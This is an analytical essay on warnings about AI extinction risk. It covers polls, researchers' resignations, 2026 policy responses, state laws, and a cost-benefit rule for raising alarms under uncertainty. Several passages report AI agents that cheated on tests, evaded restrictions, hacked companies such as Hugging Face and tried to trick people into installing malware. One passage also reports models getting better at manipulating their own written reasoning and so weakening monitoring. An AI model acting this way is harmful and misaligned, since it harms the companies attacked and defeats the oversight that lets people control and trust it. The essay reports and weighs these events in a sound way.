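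The backlash came the same day. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems. Goudarzi asked why companies so frightened of their technology kept improving it. Bender's complaint persists in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept in which Biddle (2026) argues that the tech world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real crisis between two nuclear powers.

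Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, while others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more. This is good evidence that fear of extinction does not displace other fears. It is less helpful on Biddle's point, because front-page space and senators' time are limited in a way that worry is not.

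### An audience vote and some polls

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates in Toronto held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that it does, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Before the debate 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and afterwards 64% did. LeCun and Mitchell won, because the result depends on which side moves more people.

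Audience support for the warnings fell by three points after two good opponents answered them, but nearly two-thirds still agreed. People who buy tickets to such a debate are not a representative sample of the public, and a few people leaving early could have caused the shift.

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Hinton and Bengio went public with their warnings during the months of the jump, but most Americans first saw ChatGPT in those months too. The question also doesn't mention extinction, so people worried about jobs or cheating at school would give the same answer.

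In early April 2023, just after the letter calling for a pause, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In mid-2025, the figure was 43%. Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement, two years of interviews and a Nobel Prize all came between the two polls. If the warnings were frightening the public, the figure ought to have risen. Perhaps they only stopped the fear from fading as people got used to chatbots, but that is hard to test.

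In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines two quite different answers, and the institute, which paid for the poll, wanted a high number. Still, people agreed far more about what should be allowed than they usually do when asked whether they fear AI.

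The statement had little visible effect for almost a year. No government adopted its proposal, and the companies kept saying superintelligence was their goal.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The warning that reached the most people came from a little-known researcher. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

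Coxon's argument was narrower than many of the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should be making that decision alone. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared that it would.

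Coxon also gave up the chance to own shares in Anthropic. Staff must stay six months before they own any, and he left after four, weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to make them worth more.

The response from inside Anthropic mattered at least as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company and was staying there, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), his colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety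 telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Researchers had been exchanging such estimates for years, but most people had never heard one from someone in charge of working on the problem.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the warning two days later as a "doom loop". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms. He was not a neutral judge, because he had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over limits on military use of its AI, after which the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain. He gave no reason to think Hubinger's estimate was wrong. But he shrewdly observed that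 the audience's fears of data centres, change and much else had "coalesced in one well-written tweet".

### Why this warning spread

By then Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril and got about 1 million. Coxon's post therefore reached 25 times as many views as one and 150 times as many as the other, with much the same message. (X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who actually read it was much smaller.)

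Lichtenberg's main explanation is data centres. In 2023 they were not a political issue. Several pollsters found opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate". In the same survey 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. In the first three months of 2026 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. By the summer, governors of both parties who had welcomed the industry were restricting it. People who already resented AI because of their power bills had a reason to share a post about its other dangers.

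This explains why there was an audience, but not why it responded in September, since Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and was mostly ignored. Two other things had changed since February. AI agents had attacked real companies over the summer, first OpenAI's agents and then, it emerged, Anthropic's. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) sets Coxon's post against those incidents. AI had also become much more impressive within a few days, which made a warning about superhuman machines easier to believe. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and announced its Navier–Stokes proof on the 8th, the day Coxon resigned.

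Luck may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it more. A related model from economics, the information cascade, shows how many people can come to agree on the basis of very little evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and everyone has a private hint that points the right way 70% of the time. People give their opinions one after another. If the first two both say the claim is true, a third person whose own hint points the other way should still agree with them, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. When the claim is false, the crowd ends up agreeing that it is true about 16% of the time.

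The 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right, because a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one. Hubinger's and Marks's statements are some evidence, because both had worked on the problem and knew things the crowd did not.

It is too early to say whether the episode changed public opinion for long. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. But that month's answers also reflect the summer's hacks and an election campaign in which data centres were an issue. To isolate Coxon's effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same people the same question just before and just after 8 September.

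### Summits and institutes

The best evidence that warnings changed government policy comes from Britain in 2023. Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models in April, before Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, so neither can have been the original cause. But in June it chose Ian Hogarth, an investor, to run the taskforce. He had just published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board. Sunak also announced a summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own.

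The influence can be traced from person to person here, because the governments not only responded to a public mood but also hired or consulted the people who had given the warnings. At the summit, they asked Bengio to lead a scientific report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, and Christiano later headed safety work at the American institute. Much of the 2026 evidence about cheating and monitoring comes from the British institute. That institute might have existed without the warnings, since ministers wanted Britain to matter in AI, but it would probably have studied less alarming subjects.

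It is less clear how much the warnings influenced Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a murderous AI as the villain, and that if he had not been worried before, he saw plenty more to worry about.

Governments also regulate AI for reasons other than these warnings. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, two years before any of the letters, mainly to deal with problems like biased hiring software. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models later, with ChatGPT in mind.

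Then governments turned towards competition. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, at a summit in Paris, vice president JD Vance told other leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hinton and Bengio warned more often than ever that year, but this did not change the direction of policy in Washington. Both institutes survived, though, which suggests that the warnings of 2023 had a more lasting effect through the institutes than through speeches.

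### The state laws

In California, warnings about AI had some effect even though they failed to get SB 1047 enacted. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported the bill, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was among its sponsors. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

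Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, drew on their report to write a gentler bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year to the day after the veto. It has been in force since January 2026. Companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. They don't have to hire auditors, and the state cannot stop them from releasing a model.

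New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can already register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours.

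The same people therefore connect the 2023 extinction statement to a law that companies now have to obey, although the provisions that survived mostly require companies to publish and report information. More recently, lawmakers have had a different reason to act. Five days before Coxon resigned, the lead sponsors of three such laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They wrote about agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and said these behaviours should be "a warning shot to us all".

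### Companies ask for help in slowing down

In 2023, most of the people asking for a slowdown worked outside the leading companies. By the summer of 2026, many of the people asking for one ran those companies or did their research. Coxon can't be credited with this change, given the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden security flaws |
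| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to pause AI development worldwide |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist calls for slowdowns |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 13 September | Altman backs "pacing" |
| 16 September | Hinton briefs US senators |
| 23 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveil a bill to ban superintelligence |
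| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

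That is much less than the 2023 letter asked for. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to pause later. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so they wanted someone who could check that everyone had slowed. Unlike a company, a government could do that. This is a serious argument, but it also suits companies that would like to keep going in the meantime.

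Nolan connects the letter to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The attack cannot be the whole explanation, since Anthropic had already asked in June for a way to pause. Its stated reason was that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and that AI might soon build its successors without much human oversight.

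Pachocki went further than the letter in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until shared safety standards existed, and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

Pachocki gave technical reasons. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, which it tries not to reward or penalise in training. He said OpenAI could rely on this less and less because the reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other agents, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. None of these reasons came from Hinton or a petition, and a researcher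 who sees his monitoring method failing can decide to slow down without either.

The essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) points out that on the same day, OpenAI published figures showing that its researchers now got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. Pachocki's position was not quite contradictory, because he also argued that the world needs strong, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI. But that argument can justify almost any release, and he warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

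A week later Altman said that pacing AI development would have drawbacks but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He had already told reporters in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, so although the timing suggested a response to Coxon, Coxon may only have prompted him to express an existing view more forcefully.

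### Washington in the autumn

Politicians did respond quickly to Coxon's post. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) criticised Congress for doing nothing.

On 16 September, Senator Bernie Sanders held a closed briefing for colleagues from both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton said afterwards that perhaps a year remained to set limits, HuffPost Greece reports. A week later, Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News'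 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a similar penalty to that for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

The bill comes closer than anything else in American politics to what the October 2025 statement called for, but it did not result from the briefing. Sanders had proposed a ban before Hinton spoke to the senators, and had been calling for a halt to new data centres since December 2025. The bill has not become law and has little chance of doing so while Trump is president.

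The Trump administration opposed slowing down. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Yet the administration had already done something more drastic than anything in the letters. In June, after Anthropic's models proved good at hacking, it forced the company to suspend two of them for several weeks, and it later delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It acted because of what the models could do to computers, and talk of long-term extinction risk seems to have had little to do with it.

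The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is much milder. In the one-page document, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirms that it creates no legal duties. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start".

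Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far. Coxon may well have affected its timing, since he had made those failures harder to ignore and three weeks is very fast for a government. But its content looks more like a response to the incidents themselves. Nothing in it slows anyone down, and its audits and internal controls are what an ordinary regulator would ask for after a security breach.

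Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline has arrived, so it is not yet known whether the companies will meet them. It will also matter who the auditors are and whether they can publish unfavourable findings.

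Members of Congress have made three other serious proposals, which Transformer compared on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
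| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast AI's abilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Approval before release is close to what Hinton asked for in October, when he compared AI with new medicines. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want, and its evaluators might have noticed the Hugging Face agents while OpenAI was still testing them. But most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, and Hinton thinks there is less time than that. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

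Three years ago no one in Congress was close to proposing limits on how fast AI may improve. The warnings helped change that by supplying the ideas. Licensing, outside audits and pacing had already been proposed when the incidents of 2026 gave legislators a reason to act and anger about data centres gave them voters who wanted action. Without the incidents, the ideas would probably have got no further than they had in 2025.

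### The race goes on

No leading developer has stopped building more powerful AI. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests, but both released stronger models in November. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast his company moves. On the day of the accord, he said OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could make "confident safety decisions". The company was also reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors. During Altman's speech that day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks began.

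The Next Web notes that in February Anthropic also dropped a safety promise that did not depend on what its rivals did. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and sets out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, told people to watch the lobbyists instead of the essays, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states.

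Some people think the warnings made the race worse. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky might have "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", because he had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing. But Musk helped found OpenAI because he was afraid of what Google might build, people who thought OpenAI was too careless left to found Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. To warn that AI will be powerful enough to end the world is also to predict that it will be enormously powerful, and some people who believed the warnings went to work on building it.

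Safety research has had a similar effect. Pachocki gives the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, a method that Christiano and others developed as a step towards alignment. The method was also key to building the first useful AI assistants, and so to the commercial success that now makes AI development so hard to slow down.

It is harder to know how much this sped up AI development. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 to improve translation, and chips would have become cheaper anyway. Someone would probably have built something like ChatGPT without Yudkowsky, perhaps a few years later. Those extra years would have helped only if people had used them to work on safety, and without the early warnings far fewer people would have known to do so.

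## When is it right to sound an alarm without proof?

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that a uranium nucleus splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. He realised that the fragments might release more neutrons, which could split more nuclei, and that someone might use this chain reaction to build a bomb. Szilard expected a world war and wanted to keep the idea from the Germans, so he asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to talk to Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the same thing. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.

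Rabi and Szilard went to ask Fermi why. He said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant, he said 10%. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia, he would get excited about it.

Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Bengio cites their disagreement in his essay on changing his mind about AI. He concludes that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that decision-makers should still take precautions under uncertainty.

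The two standards differ because the mistakes have different consequences. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could kill the patient. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

Szilard's precautions also took little money or time. He borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in one afternoon in March. He also asked physicists to delay publishing, but a French team published anyway. People retell the story because Szilard was right, but it does not show that Fermi's 10% estimate was wrong. If Fermi had given ten such ideas a 10% chance each and one had come true, his estimates would have been accurate, and each idea would still have been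 worth an afternoon's experiment.

### A rule for warning

A simple rule is to warn when

p × H × a > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, H is its size, a is the chance that the warning averts it, and C is the cost of a false alarm. (Strictly, the cost of a false alarm arises only if the alarm is false, but when p is small this makes little difference.)

The economist Charles Jones supplies a value for H in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. We can compare that 1% risk with a risk of one in a billion, assuming a warning has a one in 10,000 chance of averting the catastrophe.

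| | Risk of 1% | Risk of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of removing the risk, per person | $100,000 | 1 cent |
| For 340 million Americans | $34 trillion | $3.4 million |
| Value of the warning | $3.4 billion | $340 |

If a false alarm costs $1 billion in unnecessary tests, delayed products and officials' time, only the first warning is worth giving.

The result also depends on whose probability the formula uses. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which makes the warning worth about $1.3 billion, still slightly more than the false alarm costs. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% makes it worth less than $34 million. Someone who shares his view can therefore consistently oppose expensive alarms, but most of the others who have given estimates in this debate should at least want a cheap one.

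The one in 10,000 is a guess, and a tenfold error in it would change the answer for the superforecaster. The cost also depends on what the warning leads to, so a person can be right to warn even if the remedy they propose isn't justified. If the warning led the United States to halt AI development for a year at a cost of 1% of GDP, or about $300 billion, the halt would need a nearly 1% chance of averting the catastrophe to be justified.

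Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the 1% risk falls within the next two decades, though the result depends heavily on how well the spending works. In 2020 people knew that staying apart would slow the virus, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to make superintelligence safe.

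### When huge stakes outweigh tiny odds

The table counts only living Americans. If it included the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's calculation, even the one-in-a-billion risk would justify a warning. The warning would save 1,000 lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^-9 × 10^-4), worth $10 billion at the same price per life. Anyone could justify a warning about an even less likely risk by assuming more future lives.

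Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. However little you trust him, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Any rule under which you should hand it over is flawed.

Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but thinks it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. He is right about most of those estimates. The argument from a 1% risk works without counting future lives, so people who warn about AI would do better to leave out the enormous numbers of them.

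Another reason to ignore very small probabilities is that a warning might cause a disaster as well as avert one, for example by encouraging a rival to build the same technology faster. When the chance of the disaster is one in a billion, nobody can tell which effect is larger, so the enormous stakes don't help us decide whether to warn. At 1%, there is usually some evidence about whether a warning would make disaster more or less likely.

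Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger. This is a good argument for investigating the danger, but his limit would be nearly impossible to meet as a condition for going ahead, because nobody knows how to show that the risk from a radically new technology is below one in 10 million.

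### Telling Cassandra from Chicken Little

In Greek myth, Cassandra could see the future but nobody believed her. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R.P. Eddy borrowed her name for experts who correctly predict a disaster and are ignored. Their book *Warnings* (2017) proposes a way to recognise such people in advance, called the "Cassandra Coefficient". *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette, explains that the coefficient covers the person giving the warning, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics.

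Clarke thinks the most important thing is who gives the warning. He told Big Think that a true Cassandra is an internationally recognised expert who relies on data, has usually never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for acting. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he adds that such people show their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. When critics reject a warning without finding anything wrong with the data, that is a sign that it may be true.

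Much of the rest of the coefficient concerns why people ignore warnings, not whether the warnings are true. Decision-makers resist a warning if the problem is enormous, has never happened before, or would disrupt their plans, but a false warning can describe such a problem too.

A 2018 review on the blog Bayesian Investor applied the tests to Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the book's main cases. The analyst Harry Markopolos took his calculations to the financial regulator six times before Madoff's scheme collapsed. The reviewer found that the coefficient would have given Markopolos's warning fairly low priority. He also points out that thousands of equally competent people warn that something is wrong with a particular company. He picks investments for a living and ignores most of these warnings, because the correct ones look too much like the mistaken ones. The book's method is to start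 from disasters and look back for someone who predicted them, so it contains little about similar people who were wrong.

Clarke's own use of the method shows that an expert can pass every test, be right about the danger, and still inspire a forecast that is far too extreme. He counts the climate scientist James Hansen, who was right about global warming in the 1980s, as a likely Cassandra on sea level. At MIT, Clarke said the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. To rise by 6 metres between 2017 and 2050, it would have to rise about 18 centimetres a year, and it has been rising less than half a centimetre a year.

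### Alarms that failed

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found that the label fit only four. The risk was real in about a third of the cases, and in another third scientists had not settled whether it was.

The 5% figure doesn't measure how often alarms in general are false, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later evidence gave high confidence that the danger didn't exist. Their definition leaves out the scare over the MMR vaccine, since no government restricted the vaccine. That scare began with a 1998 study of 12 children, and vaccination rates in Britain fell even though large studies found no link with autism. The review is still good evidence that industries often call a danger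 imaginary when it is real.

Swine flu was one of the four genuine false alarms. In January 1976, a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. A new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. The leading experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate all Americans. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said.

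About 40 million people had the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal, and the evidence suggested that it was several times more common among vaccinated people. The government stopped the programme and later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

These experts would have passed most of Clarke and Eddy's tests, and Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what people knew. The mistake was to treat the warning and the remedy as one decision. A member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, though some members privately thought distribution would take too long. The programme also continued despite evidence that the virus was mild, including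 a British study in which six volunteers received the virus and four had minor symptoms.

Other failed alarms did more harm. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted terrible famines in the 1970s, but harvests grew faster than he expected. Fear of overpopulation helped justify India's forced sterilisation campaign in the mid-1970s. C in the formula can therefore be very large, particularly when a government uses an alarm to take away people's rights.

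It can also be hard to tell whether an alarm has failed. The review of *Warnings* lists the Y2K bug as a failed warning. People feared the bug would crash computers on 1 January 2000, but few problems occurred. Companies had spent years fixing their software, so the warning may be part of the reason. However, countries that did much less also had few problems.

### How the AI warning does on the tests

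Clarke and Eddy chose Yudkowsky as their possible Cassandra for AI, although he is a poor fit for their description of one. They call him a "divisive figure", and in 2017 his case rested on arguments, with very little data. They also told readers that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within 70 years. Fewer than half did, as the review of their book points out.

Hinton and Bengio do much better. Both are among the most respected researchers in their field, neither had made a habit of predicting disasters, and both clearly feel responsible. Bengio has broken his estimate into parts that other people can dispute. But LeCun passes the test of expertise just as easily, so that test can't settle a disagreement among the three.

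The data only partly support the warning. There is now plenty of evidence that AI agents cheat, evade restrictions and attack real computers, but nobody has data on whether this behavior could lead to humanity's permanent disempowerment. Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its seals, had warned that cold weather could make them fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while NASA's engineers estimated about one in 100. The Thiokol engineers had designed the system that failed, but no one can have that kind of knowledge of a superintelligent system that doesn't exist.

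Clarke answers this with Hansen's reply to critics who told him he wasn't using the scientific method. Hansen asked whether they wanted him to melt Greenland repeatedly. For some dangers, conclusive data would arrive too late to be useful. That is also true of AI takeover. But it is equally true of imaginary dangers, so it justifies the lack of conclusive data and isn't evidence that the danger is real.

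Some critics have called the warning crazy or blamed it on marketing, which Clarke would take as a bad sign for their side, but Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor have found specific weaknesses in the argument. The AI warning easily passes the tests for whether governments should investigate it, but that doesn't show it is true.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price replies that people can worry about both, and that rules made now will affect what is possible later.

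Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms. They ran three studies, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read five headlines with opening texts. ChatGPT had rewritten all of these in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

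The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the first study they also *raised* ratings of its capability to cause present harms, by 0.18. The best evidence for distraction came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). The effect disappeared in the third and largest study.

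The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and years of coverage might affect them differently. To find out whether talk of extinction also distracts legislators, a researcher could check whether parliaments that debate it pass fewer laws on deepfakes or biased hiring software.

### Trust, fear and the race

Repeated alarms can make people less likely to respond. If every alarm that seems false makes people 10% less likely to act on the next one, five of them reduce the chance of action to 59% of what it was. This is a particular problem for people who give honest probabilities. If Hubinger is right that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, there is a 90% chance that it won't, and many people will then conclude that he was wrong.

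Warnings about extinction may not move the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, a public warning about extinction is less likely to prevent a disaster than campaigners hope, and a private briefing for officials may be more useful. Campaigners could also talk about jobs because it works better. That is honest if they are worried about jobs, but if they want a ban on superintelligence for other reasons, they should say so.

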